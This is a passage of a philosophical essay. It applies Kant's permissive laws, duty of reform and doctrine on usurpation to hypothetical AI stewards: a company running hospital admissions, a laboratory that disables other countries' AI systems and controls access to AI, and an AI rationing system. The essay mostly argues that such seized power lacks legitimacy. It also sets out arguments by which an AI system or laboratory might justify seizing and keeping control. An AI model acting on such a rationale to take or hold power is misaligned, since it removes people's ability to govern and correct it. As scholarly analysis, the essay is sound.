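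Klein (2022), in *Permissive Laws and Teleology in Kant's Juridical and Political Philosophy*, agrees that the usual readings have problems but thinks Kant's concept can be saved. He relates it to practical teleology, which explains moral and legal ideas by the ends they serve, and argues that the system of rights itself is in some way directed toward an end. An approach like this could connect the woman's field and the king's constitution, although one is private property and the other is a form of government. Neither is fully rightful yet, and Kant may allow both because they are stages on the way to a condition that is.

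Brecher thinks Klein misunderstands Kant's postulate about property. Klein bases his interpretation on the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where postulates are beliefs that morality gives us reason to hold, such as belief in God. But Kant calls the property postulate a permissive law, not the other way around, and a permissive law is a rule for action. Brecher concludes that Kant's theory of religious and moral belief does not explain the postulate.

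A teleological reading may also permit too much. In *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant argues that nature uses even war and selfishness to drive people toward republics. A tyrant whose wars empty his treasury might then serve the right end by accident, when he has to call a parliament to raise taxes. To exclude him, a defender of the reading would need to add that the ruler's own policy must aim at a republic. That requirement would fit the duty of reform, but it goes beyond asking which end an arrangement serves.

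### A license with conditions

Brecher defends a reading, published online in December 2025, that he first worked out to explain Kant's views on marriage. He agrees with Brandt that a permissive law starts from a prohibition, but he thinks it works like a license rather than tolerating a wrong. The law forbids driving on public roads without a license. This prohibition doesn't apply to a licensed driver, so she is not an offender whom the police have decided to ignore. If she loses her license and drives home anyway, she breaks the law, even if she drives exactly as she did the day before.

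Brecher argues mainly from Kant's demand that a prohibition include the conditions of any permission. A single law containing both would contradict itself if it allowed people to do what it forbade. Kant also says that permissive laws come from pure reason and that the latitude they give is not an exception to the rule of right. It follows that the prohibition never covered the acts that meet the conditions. Kant makes a similar point in his lecture notes of 1793–94, where he distinguishes prohibitions that hold in all circumstances from those that hold in most, and says that only the latter leave room for a permissive law (27:514). One of his examples is the force that founds a state.

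#### Kant's textbooks

Achenwall and Baumgarten help show where Kant got the idea of a permissive law. Both describe it as a kind of prohibitive law, and Kant lectured from Baumgarten's ethics textbooks starting in 1759 and Achenwall's natural law textbooks starting in 1767. The textbooks he taught from had therefore linked the term to prohibition before he used it in print, which counts against Hruschka's claim that it refers to indifferent acts.

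Kant also had a reason to change the textbook account, in which a permissive law prohibits other people from hindering the person with the permission. Brecher points out that such a law binds only those other people. It isn't a law for the person with the permission, because Kant thinks a law must make something necessary for the person it addresses. Kant directs the prohibition and the permission at the same person, which makes the permissive law a real law for her. The woman with the fence and the king who has not yet freed his duchy both remain under a law even while they benefit from the permission.

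This history is helpful but not conclusive. Brecher acknowledges that in a draft for the *Metaphysics of Morals* (23:384), Kant himself described permissive law as Achenwall did. Kant evidently did not use a single definition in all his writings.

#### Land and children

The passage on land (6:267) gives the license reading stronger support. It begins with a prohibition, since one person may not decide alone what everyone else may use. The permission then covers a first occupant who respects the idea of a united will, until others are willing to join her in setting up a court. Suppose she fences her land in May and the others agree in June to set up a court. If she still keeps everyone out by force in July and refuses to let the court hear the case, she no longer has the permission, even though the fence is the same. Brecher considers this the closest parallel in the Doctrine of Right to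 the permissions in *Toward Perpetual Peace*, because it allows something only within a condition that people have a duty to leave.

Hasan (2020), in *The provisionality of property rights in Kant's Doctrine of Right*, argues that property claims in a state of nature anticipate a condition in which individuals no longer decide on their own who may make such claims. He rejects both the view that making these claims wrongs other people and the view that they are already complete rights that lack only security.

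Vujeva thinks this is only half of the explanation. On his account, the woman's claim gets its force from the idea of a united will that already applies in the state of nature, not just from the state that will come later. He concludes that a permissive law alone can't give her even a provisional right. If he is correct about a field, such a law alone could hardly give a ruler public authority, though Vujeva does not discuss rulers.

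Kant's third permissive law in the Doctrine of Right (6:276–284) concerns power over spouses, children and household servants. Parents may bring back a runaway child, by force if necessary, and may reclaim the child from anyone else. Kant thinks that in this respect they possess the child as if she were a thing. But they may not harm or sell her, and they have this power only so that they can raise and educate her. Their right comes from a duty they have because they brought her into the world without her consent, and it ends automatically when she comes of age.

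The license reading explains this case much better than Brandt's does. A mother who fetches her five-year-old home from the street is doing what she should, not committing a wrong that reason tolerates until the child turns eighteen. The license would not cover locking up her grown daughter.

An AI steward that claimed to be raising humanity to maturity could not simply rely on this permission. Kant bases it on the parents' responsibility for bringing the child into existence, and he rejects governments that treat their citizens as children. The parental case shows only that a permissive law can allow power over people under strict conditions, and that this power can expire.

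#### Objections to the license reading

Kant's phrase "tainted with injustice" is the most obvious problem for Brecher, because a king who keeps an unjust constitution in force seems to remain a wrongdoer. Brecher replies that the permission applies to postponing a change, and only as far as the delay is needed to remedy the injustice. The constitution can therefore be unjust while the king does nothing wrong by keeping it for now, provided he is changing it as fast as he safely can. A doctor who inherits a patient on a harmful drug may be in a similar position. If stopping suddenly would kill the patient, the doctor acts correctly by reducing the dose over several weeks, even though the drug does harm every day.

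A second objection concerns property. In his earlier work on the permissive law, Vujeva argues that Kant's basic principle of right doesn't prohibit owning external things. The principle covers only actions, and the permissive law extends it to possession. On this view, the woman's claim to the field was never forbidden, so there is no prohibition for a license to limit. Brecher can answer that she also stops her neighbor from crossing the field, and the principle applies to that. This answer seems convincing, because the neighbor would hardly care about her claim if it didn't restrict where he could walk.

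The license reading therefore has the best support overall, though Brandt's remains a serious alternative for constitutions. The choice between them could matter to the people of the duchy. Suppose the king needs eight years to restore their freedom safely. If he was committing a tolerated wrong, they might have a claim to compensation for those years, even though nobody could force him to act sooner. They would have no claim for delays he could not avoid if he had a license. Neither Brandt nor Brecher discusses compensation.

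### A ruler who stops reforming

Suppose a king reforms his constitution for ten years and then stops, although he could safely continue. None of these scholars discusses this case in detail, but their readings seem to lead to different conclusions about it.

For Brandt, a king who has stopped reforming was a wrongdoer all along, and it is uncertain whether reason still tolerates his rule. It might, if his rule only has to be capable of leading to a republic one day. Flikschuh's requirement that people act in preparation for a rightful condition suggests a stricter answer, since this king is no longer preparing for one.

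The power-conferring reading would favor the controller most, but only if we extended it from land to government. He would then hold a valid power while neglecting a duty, much as a man who neglects his farm still owns it. Hruschka and Byrd don't extend it this way, and their account of *Toward Perpetual Peace* gives the king a justification that he can lose.

On the license reading, the king fails two of the conditions for delay, because he no longer needs it and no longer works toward change. He could therefore no longer claim permission to keep the constitution as it is. His subjects still would not be entitled to overthrow him, since Kant denies them that right even against an unjust ruler.

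The last column of the table and the whole row on Klein contain inferences from each reading, not conclusions that the scholars themselves draw.

| Reading | While the king reforms | After he stops |
|---|---|---|
| Brandt and Flikschuh | He commits a wrong that reason tolerates | He is still a wrongdoer. The toleration ends on Flikschuh's version and might continue on Brandt's |
| Byrd and Hruschka on *Toward Perpetual Peace* | He has a justification for an otherwise prohibited act | He loses the justification |
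| The power over land, extended to government | He holds valid power | He still holds valid power but violates a duty |
| Tierney | The concept is too unstable to describe his position | It gives no clear answer |
| Klein | His rule serves the end of a republic, which may justify it for now | It loses this justification, unless it still serves that end |
| Brecher | He does nothing wrong by delaying | He is outside the license, and the prohibition applies to him in full |

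## The view that whoever holds public power must reform it

Kant's duty of reform applies to a king because he holds a public office, which he keeps even if he stops reforming. An AI steward holds no such office. But Kant cares little about how rulers came to power, so one can argue that a steward who has taken over the work of a state has also taken on the duty to reform it. This argument draws on Kant's texts and on Jacob Weinrib's account of constitutional reform. Both concern states, so applying the argument to AI is an inference.

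### Weinrib's two principles

In *The Principles of Constitutional Reform* (2019), Weinrib objects that, under the leading political and constitutional theories, it does not matter whether liberal democracies emerge, survive or improve. He uses Kant to explain why states have a duty to become liberal democracies and why they do wrong when they retreat from liberal democracy.

Like Kant, Weinrib distinguishes what makes something a state from what makes a state just, and his theory has a principle for each.

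Prussia in 1794 met only the standard for being a state. It had courts and, from that year, a comprehensive legal code, so a miller who quarreled with his neighbor over water could get a ruling that bound them both. But the code divided Prussians into hereditary estates with different rights, and the miller had no say in it. On Weinrib's view, the king had a duty to change the code, though the miller still had to obey the ruling.

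Both duties rest on Kant's objection to private rule, though they may seem to conflict. A king can't demand obedience on the grounds that private rule is wrong and then ignore that objection when the private rule is his own.

Weinrib calls the duty of reform a public one. If this means that it belongs to the office, a new king inherits it with the crown. This would also explain why a usurper has it. If only rulers with a good title had the duty, a general who seized the throne would have fewer duties than the king he deposed.

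### How power began

Kant tells subjects not to investigate the origin of supreme power with a view to acting on what they find (6:318–319). Their duty is the same whether the state began with a contract or force came first and law followed. His reason is again that there is no judge. The people could rule on the king's title only if they were already united under a lawmaking will, and the only such will they have is the existing authority's. A subject who discovers that the dynasty forged its claim may write a history book about it, but he may not stop paying his taxes.

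Kant applies the same reasoning to revolutions, even though he condemns them. Once a revolution succeeds and establishes a new constitution, subjects must obey the new order even though it began unlawfully (6:322–323). A royalist baker in Paris in 1796 therefore owed the Directory, then the government, the same obedience he had once owed Louis XVI. Kant adds that a deposed monarch who chooses to fight for his throne keeps his right to it, because the revolt was unjust. The new government can thus have authority over the baker even though it wronged the king by taking power.

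In the first appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace*, Kant says it is not enough for each person to want a lawful constitution. They must all want it together, and no individual can bring that about. In practice, then, he expects a rightful condition to begin with force and public law to come later. He doubts that a lawgiver who has just forced a crowd of people into a nation will let them choose their own constitution. Few states would have any authority if a violent beginning ruled it out.

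Kant addresses these remarks to subjects. He tells the baker to obey, but he gives the people who seized power no defense, so an unauthorized AI steward could not cite the remarks to justify itself. In the same appendix, Kant lists the maxims of unscrupulous politicians. The first is *fac et excusa*, roughly "act first and make excuses later". The politician seizes power when the chance arises, because violence is easier to justify afterward than to argue for in advance. A laboratory that took control during a crisis and then hired philosophers to argue that it had been entitled to would be following this maxim.

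Kant also requires obedience to a new constitution, and a constitution is more than a new power. In 1797, a reviewer in a Göttingen journal found it paradoxical that the mere idea of sovereignty should oblige people to obey anyone who presents himself as their master. Kant replied that wherever laws unite a people under a ruler, there is a rightful constitution in the general sense of the term, and nobody may resist it, however great its faults (6:371–372). His reply assumes that laws unite the people, so it doesn't cover someone who has only presented himself as their master.

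### The argument applied to an AI steward

The case for giving an AI steward the duty of reform can be set out in five steps:

1. The steward secures rights between persons. Its decisions settle what each person may have and do, and it holds everyone to them.
2. Power of this kind subjects people to someone else's will, and only everyone's freedom can justify it. The holder's intelligence and good intentions cannot.
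3. Everyone's freedom is fully secure only in a republic, where people give themselves laws through representatives.
4. Whoever exercises a power must meet the terms on which it can be justified.
5. The steward must therefore bring the arrangement closer to a republic, as far as the conditions for delay require, however it gained control.

Under the fourth premise, the steward can't escape the duty by denying that it governs. A company that in fact decides who gets a hospital bed governs, even if it says that it only sells a service and never asked to rule anyone. A disclaimer in its terms of service doesn't end its duty, just as a king could not end his duties by calling himself a private citizen.

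The conclusion is also limited because it requires the steward to work toward a republic but leaves open whether the steward must give up its own position in the process, as Kant thought Louis XVI had done by calling the Estates General.

#### The company in a working state

In the domestic case, the first premise is false. When the company's system refuses a woman a hospital bed, she can sue, and a judge can order the hospital to admit her. The state secures her rights, and the company's decisions have legal effect only as far as the law allows. The company is a powerful subject of the state if it complies with the order, and a rebel against an existing public authority if it cuts off the courthouse's electricity instead.

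The duty of reform therefore falls on parliament, which has to bring the company's power under law. Weinrib's claim that a state does wrong by retreating from liberal democracy is relevant because a parliament that lets a company take over hospital admissions without voting on it has given up part of its work.

The second premise still applies to the company, since its power over patients needs a justification that respects their freedom. But the company can provide one by submitting to parliament's laws, so it does not have to invent a constitution.

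#### The laboratory and the world

The first premise is harder to defend in the global case, where it is true of a narrow set of rights at most. The laboratory decides who may build advanced AI and on what terms other people may use it, and no court can overrule it on behalf of everyone affected. But it decides little else. If a Kenyan hospital and an Indian drug company dispute a patent, they can go to courts that existed before the laboratory did.

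The third premise is also less certain here. Given Kant's doubts about a world government, it is unclear what kind of republic the laboratory should work toward. At most, one can safely infer that the laboratory would have to help states build common institutions for decisions about AI, and these institutions might fall well short of a world republic.

#### The rationing system

The machine case fits the first premise best. The system applies one set of rules to everybody, keeps one household from taking another's share of food, and stops deliveries to those who cheat. The fourth premise is harder to apply, because it presupposes someone who can have duties.

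For Kant, a person is a being to whom we can attribute actions (6:223). He says that the head of state is only a thing of thought until a physical person represents the supreme authority and makes it effective (6:338). Kant had human rulers in mind and did not consider whether an artificial one could qualify. If the rationing system is not a person in his sense, it neither rules nor neglects its duties. The households would then live under rules that nobody is responsible for, and the duty to reform would fall on whoever could regain control of the system.

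If the system can act on reasons and answer for what it does, the fourth premise may apply to it directly. It would then have the same duty as a human steward.

### Power without law

The main objection to the argument is that controlling something everyone needs does not by itself secure anyone's rights. Suppose a man builds a dam above the valley where the woman fenced her field. He can flood anyone's land, so everyone does what he tells them. But his power adds no law to the valley. The woman and her neighbor still disagree about the path to the river, and he doesn't care who is right as long as both send him grain.

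Kant writes that every state contains a lawmaking, an executive and a judicial authority, and he compares them to the parts of a logical argument (6:313). The lawmaker supplies the general rule, the executive orders people to act according to it, and the judge concludes what is right in the particular case. For example, a lawmaker might forbid fences that block the only path to water. An official would then make sure people followed the rule, and a judge would decide whether a particular fence blocks such a path. The man with the dam does none of these things. If he posted rules about paths, had someone hear disputes fairly and made both sides accept the result, he would begin to look like a ruler.

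By this standard, most AI stewards would fall seriously short. The laboratory's terms of use resemble legislation, and it can enforce them by cutting people off. But if only its own employees hear complaints, and they answer to the managers who wrote the terms, it has hardly anything like a court. The rationing system has rules and can enforce them, but a family whose ration it miscalculated may have nowhere to appeal.

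These gaps alone do not settle the matter. Kant counts despotism as a form of government even though a despot both makes and carries out the laws. An AI steward could therefore combine functions that a republic would separate and still run something like a state. If a function is missing altogether, the steward's claim to run one is much weaker.

#### Barbarism

In the *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), Kant classifies political conditions by whether they contain law, freedom and *Gewalt*, usually translated as "force" (7:330–331).

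| Condition | Law | Freedom | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anarchy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Despotism | Yes | No | Yes |
| Barbarism | No | No | Yes |
| Republic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The man who controls the dam rules by what Kant calls barbarism. Kant says only a republic deserves to be called a true civil constitution, so it is unclear whether despotism has any authority.

The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein holds that a despotic regime is still a state but a barbaric one is not. *Ripstein, Kant and barbarism* (2010), Crooked Timber's review of his book on Kant, explains that without this distinction, Kant's ban on rebellion would seem to imply that it was wrong to rise up against the Nazis. A despotic state may be unjust and oppressive, but it still protects people's property and personal security. A barbaric regime guarantees neither, so Ripstein can deny that the ban applies to rebellion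 against it.

Helga Varden, in *Kant's Four Political Conditions*, instead thinks that a despotism's laws can give people prudential reasons to obey but cannot morally oblige them. In Varden's account, such laws rest on something contingent, such as a religion or one culture's idea of the good, and not on universal principles of freedom. In Varden's view, scholars who count despotism as a minimally just state have trouble distinguishing Kant's theory from legal positivism, the view that a law can be valid whether or not it is just.

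This is hard to reconcile with Kant's preference for even a very defective lawful constitution over none, or with his reply to the Göttingen reviewer. Ripstein's position therefore fits Kant's texts better, but Varden's warning is still relevant to AI stewards. A company that imposed its own content and safety policies on a whole population would be enforcing one group's idea of the good, even if it published the policies and applied them consistently.

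Varden also argues that actual societies always contain a mixture of all four conditions, and uses Norway, a constitutional democracy, to show how other political forces can operate within republican institutions. The same could be true of a steward. The laboratory might publish clear rules for using its system and let users vote on some of them, while secretly sabotaging rival projects without following any rule. Asking whether the laboratory as a whole is a state would then be too simple. Any authority it had would extend only to the matters on which it provided law.

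#### A duty without authority

A steward that fails the test for being a state still has a duty to enter a rightful condition with others, as everyone in a state of nature does. The man with the dam owes this to the people below it, but he can't claim their obedience in the meantime. A despot who runs a working state can claim obedience while he reforms it, at least on Weinrib's and Ripstein's views. It is therefore much easier to show that an AI steward must help to establish public authority than to show that it has any itself.

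A steward might try to add the missing institutions. The laboratory could publish a legal code, hire retired judges and let them overrule its managers. In the valley, this would probably count in its favor, because Kant expects public law to arise from force and the people there have no other court.

In a country with a working parliament, the same steps would make the company's position worse, since it would be setting up a rival state. The global case lies in between. People already have courts for most purposes, but none that can settle their disputes with the laboratory. A tribunal limited to those disputes might be an improvement, but one that also took over patent and property cases would displace institutions with a better claim to decide them. If that also counted as an improvement, a steward could gain authority simply by extending its control into more areas of life.

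### When the holder of power neglects the duty

For Kant, a ruler who neglects reform is blameworthy but keeps his authority. Kant says that the head of state has rights against his subjects but no duties that they can force him to perform (6:319). But in "Theory and Practice", he rejects Thomas Hobbes's claim that a head of state cannot wrong a citizen, and says that the people have rights against the head of state that they can never give up, although they may not use force to defend them (8:303–304).

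Weinrib's two principles seem to have the same result. A king who leaves an unjust code in force for thirty years does a public wrong throughout that time. But if his courts still settle disputes between millers, he still governs a state, and the millers must obey its rulings.

On Ripstein's view, the king can lose his authority, but not through mere neglect. He would have to stop protecting his subjects' persons and property, for example by letting his soldiers rob and kill them at will. Grgić, in a 2023 doctoral thesis, also holds that nobody owes obedience to a barbaric regime and that people may justifiably resist it. But he denies that they have a right of rebellion in the strict sense, because rights in Kant's system presuppose a legitimate state. How they may resist is a separate question about enforcement.

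Elisabeth Ellis offers a more demanding test in *Kant's Politics* (2005). Ellis extends provisional right from property to existing institutions and practices that are consistent with the possibility of progress. Kant's remark about provisional right in states that are not yet pure republics gives this some support. But that remark concerns people's rights within the state, so treating the ruler's own standing as provisional requires a further step.

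Messina, in *Political Obligations and Provisional Rights*, agrees with Ellis that Kant's politics has to be read in this light, and argues that in our world rights to external things are always provisional and never conclusive. If so, even a democratic parliament can offer only provisional right. But it leaves progress possible in a way that an AI steward whom nobody can replace does not, because voters can replace the parliament at the next election and it can amend its own laws.

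Under Ellis's test, neglect seems to differ from obstruction, though this is an inference from her general standard. A king who does nothing for thirty years but leaves the schools and newspapers alone may still rule a country that can improve. Another king might run excellent courts and protect everyone's property while permanently banning political discussion. On Ripstein's view, this second king would be a despot with authority, but on Ellis's he would lose the protection of provisional right because he has closed off the ways his subjects could come to govern themselves.

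The laboratory in the global case would find this test especially hard to pass. A king can rarely make progress impossible, because he will die and his censors will miss things. A laboratory might come closer to making it impossible if it stopped everyone else from building a comparable system, especially if that included a public body that states had set up to govern AI. Even if the laboratory applied its rules fairly and kept everyone's property safe, it could still fail Ellis's test because it had made sure that nobody could ever take over from it.

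## The view that seized power must be given up at once

A laboratory that left a public body free to replace it would pass Ellis's test, but it would still have to explain how it came to hold its power. Kant tells subjects not to act on what they find out about the origin of their government, but he is stricter with people who hold something without a title to it. In the footnote on permissive laws in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (8:347–348), he lets some of them keep it for a time and requires others to give it up immediately, depending on the condition in which they acquired it. The footnote is about territory, but if its reasoning also applies to control of AI, many unauthorized AI stewards have no permission to delay giving up that control.

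### Honest possession

The king whose grandfather bought a duchy may keep it for now because Kant considers his possession honest, though not lawful. It counts as honest because states, which had no common court above them, generally accepted such purchases at the time. The grandfather's sincere belief that a king could buy a duchy would presumably not have been enough if no one else had shared it, and the king can't fix the title today by persuading his neighbors to accept it.

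Kant adds that the permission would not cover the same thing acquired in the same way in civil society. Possession would then be an injury, and it would have to end as soon as its unlawfulness came to light.

Suppose a farmer buys a horse from a man who seems to own it, and a year later the police prove that he stole it. The farmer acted in good faith, so nobody will punish her, but she can't keep the horse until after the harvest just because plowing would be difficult without it. In the Doctrine of Right (6:302–303), Kant does let a buyer keep a stolen horse if she bought it at a public market and followed the official rules. This buyer's title comes from market law and the court that applies it, not from her honesty.

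Kant does not explain why the place of acquisition matters so much, but his reasons for allowing delay suggest an answer. The king may wait only because the duchy can't yet survive on its own. Inside a working state, a court or ministry can take charge of a disputed thing the same day and look after it while people argue about who should have it, so there is no similar reason to wait.

A usurping company might try to get around this by shutting down parliament and the courts, then claiming the milder rule that applies in a state of nature. This would not work, because Kant's test is whether the acquisition took place in a state of nature, and the company began its takeover while parliament was still sitting.

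### The company and the hospital beds

In the domestic case, the company acquired its power over hospital beds inside civil society, and parliament never gave it that power. By the standard of Kant's footnote, the company must give up the power as soon as anyone shows that the company has no right to it.

The company can in effect exercise public power even though it wrote the software, owns the servers and signed a contract with each hospital. It will object on those grounds that it seized nothing, but *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) explains how a firm's decisions can remain private in legal form and still work like rules about access to a public space. On its account, the risk to human rights is greatest when people need the service to take part in social or economic life, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it decides, and can't get an effective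 review. The size of the firm is not wrong in itself. A patient needs the hospital and has no say in which admissions system it uses. The company is in effect exercising public power over her if it also keeps its criteria secret and no judge can review a refusal in time to help her.

*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) makes the more general claim that private AI firms hold public authority in fact without the ordinary forms of public authorization. Kant would not call this authority at all, but the description helps to identify what the company has to give up. It must give up the final decision on who gets a bed, but it may keep its servers because it acquired them lawfully.

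The company might also say that the hospitals agreed. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) gives two reasons to doubt that this kind of agreement confers authority. Staying with a system shows consent only if there is a reasonable alternative, and one party's choice can settle matters for others who never agreed. The second reason applies here because the patients did not sign the hospitals' contracts.

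The company can give up its power at once and still keep the system running for patients, who would suffer if it were switched off. It can accept today that the health ministry makes the admission rules, hand over the criteria and the passwords, and keep its engineers at work under the ministry's instructions. If the ministry then asks it to run the system for another six months, the company is acting for a public authority during that time and does not need permission from Kant's permissive law. The king can't do the same, because the duchy has no ministry to take over from him.

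Kant's wording allows the company some leeway before the discovery. It may have signed up one hospital after another for ten years without anyone on its board or in parliament noticing that it controlled admissions for the whole country. During those years it held its power in good faith, at least if it did not avoid finding out. That good faith ends when an auditor adds up the contracts and publishes the result.

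### Acting first and justifying later

Kant's attack on the maxim *fac et excusa*, "act first and make excuses later" (8:374), gives a further reason to exclude such a company from the permission. Kant observes that the boldness of seizing power makes the person seem sincerely convinced that he is in the right, and that success is his best defense afterward. He thinks the maxim works especially well inside a state, because whoever holds supreme power also makes the laws, and people must obey without arguing.

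The usurper takes advantage of the duty of obedience, which Kant defends even toward a government that came to power by revolution. If the permission for defective constitutions covered anyone who seized public power and then promised reform, the usurper would have an excuse in advance. Breaking the prohibition would qualify him for the exception it contains, so the prohibition would hardly limit anyone.

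The next maxim on Kant's list is *si fecisti, nega*, "if you did it, deny it" (8:374–375). A ruler who has taken over a neighboring people blames human nature, saying that anyone who does not strike first will certainly be conquered. An AI laboratory would be making a similar excuse if it said it had to take control before a less careful rival did. The rival may be real, and Kant does not show that such fears are always false. He objects that the politician uses the fear to deny responsibility for something he chose to do.

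Neither maxim describes the company that drifted into control of hospital admissions. It had no plan to take over, so it had nothing to excuse. It would start to follow *fac et excusa* only if it read the auditor's report and then commissioned a study to justify staying in charge.

### Whether anyone authorized the laboratories

A steward could escape this argument by showing that somebody had authorized it. Lazar separates the question of who may hold power from the questions of what they use it for and how. His example is Facebook's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. Lazar finds its rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but says it lacks authority to govern because Facebook created it by its own decision. In his view, authority to govern has to come from the community subject to the power, through democratic procedures.

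Later events support his doubts about the Board. Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, recounts how Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking in January 2025 and rewrote the platform's rules on speech without consulting or warning the Board. A company that can ignore its overseer whenever it likes has not really handed over any power.

Lazar then asks on what basis AI laboratories consider themselves democratically authorized to pursue such a disruptive technology. He notes that researchers at these laboratories tend to see their task as making future systems do what people want. Success would show only that they were using their power for good ends. In *AGI and Democracy*, Lazar and Pascal ask the more basic question of whether democracies should allow the pursuit of artificial general intelligence at all.

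Other writers have looked for an authorization and not found one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) rates the laboratories' voluntary safety commitments as failing on legitimacy, because government officials and company executives negotiated the White House commitments without public deliberation or a legislative vote. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) describes a "political community deficit", meaning that no democratic body has the authority to decide which principles govern the behavior of AI. Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, has written such principles, which it calls a constitution. When members of the public drafted one, they put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility than the company had. This suggests that who writes the principles makes a practical difference, even when the company takes the task seriously. Laws now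 bind AI companies in several places, but restricting what a company may do does not authorize it to govern.

Not all of these criticisms show that a laboratory has seized power in Kant's sense. Lazar's question is mainly about the right to build the technology, and building a machine on one's own premises does not yet make the builder anyone's ruler. One of Stanger's examples does not show a seizure of power either. In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its most capable model and offered it to about 50 vetted partners instead. Stanger grants that this may have been the responsible course but objects that a single firm made the decision alone. On Kant's view of freedom, however, refusing to sell something usually takes nothing from anyone else. A laboratory comes much closer to ruling other people if it stops them from building their own system.

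Lazar's standard is also stricter than Kant's. Kant accepts an unelected king as a public authority, so a royal decree could authorize a company that no voter had approved. But the company in the domestic case has neither a vote nor a decree behind it, so it fails both standards.

### The laboratory's reply

The laboratory in the global case has a much better answer. It can argue that the farmer had to return the horse because there was a court to return it through, while the people affected by its AI system live in many countries and have no common court or parliament. Kant holds that states are in a state of nature toward one another. On that view, the laboratory acquired its power outside civil society, where the milder rule applies.

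Another possible argument comes from Kant's lectures on ethics of 1793–94, which survive in the notes of Johann Friedrich Vigilantius, a lawyer who attended them (27:514–516). Kant holds that might must not replace right, but he makes an exception for founding a state, which he thinks requires force. Because the state of nature conflicts with what morality demands, he infers that nature permits the force needed to leave it.

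Suppose three countries are each about to activate AI systems that could shut down the others' power grids, and no international body can stop them. An AI laboratory disables all three systems and announces that it will keep control of the technology until the countries have set up a common authority. The laboratory has used force where no common law existed, and says it did so to establish one. If Kant permitted the first founders of states to use force for this purpose, it is not obvious why he would forbid the laboratory to do the same.

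Brecher's reading of the passage in the lectures is narrower. He thinks Kant permits this force only in a state of nature, and only if the person uses it to establish legal institutions that could not be established any other way. Under those conditions, he thinks, using it is a duty. These limits exclude much of what a powerful laboratory might do. The laboratory averted a danger by disabling the three systems, but it did not establish any legal institutions. It would come closer to meeting Brecher's conditions if it drew up a charter for a common court with the three countries and obeyed the court's first ruling against it. It would not meet them if it went on selling access to its own system on its own terms.

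The necessity condition is also hard to satisfy. Governments have negotiated treaties about dangerous weapons before, though often slowly. The laboratory would have to show that governments could not have reached an agreement in time, and it would be judging this in its own favor.

Lazar makes a similar exception for cases where unaccountable power is the only means to an end important enough to override the objections to it, as when a government assumes emergency powers against a grave and urgent threat. But he thinks such emergencies should be rare, and that outside them we should try to resolve the objections instead of overriding them. An emergency could therefore excuse the laboratory for disabling the three systems in March, but it would be a poor reason for still controlling everyone's access to AI a year later if the danger had passed.

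#### People who already have a state

Most people are not in a state of nature, even if the world as a whole is. A woman in Nairobi, for example, has courts, a parliament and a constitution. Kant's founders use force on people who have no common law, whereas the laboratory would use it on people who already live under the laws of their own states.

Kant thinks individuals and states differ in an important way (8:355–356). He says that individuals in a lawless condition ought to leave it, but that one can't say quite the same of states. States already have a legal constitution internally, so others may no longer impose their own idea of right by forcing them into a larger one. Peace is still an immediate duty for states, but they have to reach it by agreement. Kant hopes that a powerful and enlightened people will one day form a republic, which other states could join in a gradually expanding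 federation.

Applied to AI, this would let the laboratory's home country invite other countries to join an institution for governing the technology. It would not let the laboratory force them to join, however good its draft charter was. The laboratory might reply that it coerces only companies, not governments. But if it sabotaged a public AI system that a government had decided to build, it would be overruling that country's public authority.

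### Founding a colony for a good purpose

Kant discusses a case much closer to the laboratory's in two passages on colonies in the Doctrine of Right. In the first (6:266), he supposes that we have come to live near a people by our own will, not through nature or chance, and that they offer no prospect of a civil union with us. He asks whether we may found a colony by force to bring them into a rightful condition. His examples include Native Americans and the Khoikhoi of southern Africa. He answers that we may not, because a principle that allowed this would approve any means to a good end.

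In the second passage (6:353), Kant says that settlers need a contract to take land that shepherds or hunters depend on, and that the contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance. Colonizers cite benefits such as civilizing the inhabitants, but Kant says that good intentions do not remove the injustice of the means. He also rejects the objection that the whole earth might still be without law if people had always had such scruples about using force at the beginning. He compares it to the excuse of revolutionaries who want to be unjust once so that justice can flourish more securely afterward.

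The objection Kant rejects in 1797 closely resembles his own argument in the lectures a few years earlier. He may have changed his mind. Kleingeld (2014), in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism*, argues that Kant defended European colonial rule until the early 1790s and turned against it in the middle of the decade. In lectures from about 1782, he told students that India would be happier under a European sovereign. In 1792, he was still discussing whether anyone would ever manage to bring the indigenous peoples of Canada into a lawful condition. Kleingeld connects these views to the racial hierarchy he taught in the same period, which ranked non-white peoples as incapable of governing themselves. By 1795, Kant was condemning Europeans who had brought troops into India under the pretext of setting up trading posts and had then brought oppression, war and famine (8:358–359).

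Scholars disagree about how complete this change was. *Colonialism in Kant's Political Philosophy* (Williams 2014) describes a dispute over whether Kant's account of colonialism is continuous with his earlier views on race. Interpreters such as Robert Bernasconi think it is, while others, including Kleingeld and Allen Wood, do not. Kleingeld also discusses Thomas McCarthy, who thinks Kant condemned colonialism as a violation of right but still regarded it as necessary for the spread of civilization. McCarthy's reading would help the laboratory little, because an act can be wrong even if it turns out to be historically useful.

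If Kleingeld is right about the dates, the Vigilantius lectures came close to the time when Kant changed his mind about colonies, so they are a weak basis for claiming a right to found institutions by force among other peoples. But that change can't be the whole explanation, because in *Toward Perpetual Peace* Kant still expects that, in practice, only force can bring a rightful condition into being (8:371).

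A better one may be that Kant treats neighbors and newcomers differently. The woman with the fence and the man with the cattle live in the same valley and can't avoid each other, so each may insist that the other enter a common legal order. European settlers created contact by crossing an ocean, then used that contact to justify ruling. On this reading, which goes beyond what Kant says, the laboratory resembles the settlers. It chose to build the system that brought it into conflict with people on every continent, so it can't claim that the conflict was unavoidable and therefore entitles it to govern them.

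The laboratory could answer that someone else would soon have built such a system, and people would then have faced the same conflict, but a Dutch trading company could have said the same about the English. The history of these companies also warns where such reasoning can lead. Stanger compares today's AI firms to the East India Company, a private firm that collected taxes, raised armies and administered justice for millions of people before the British Crown stepped in. The comparison exaggerates what AI firms do now, since none has an army. It fits the imagined laboratory better, because the laboratory could begin by selling a service and end by deciding what other countries may build.

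### The general opinion the laboratory lacks

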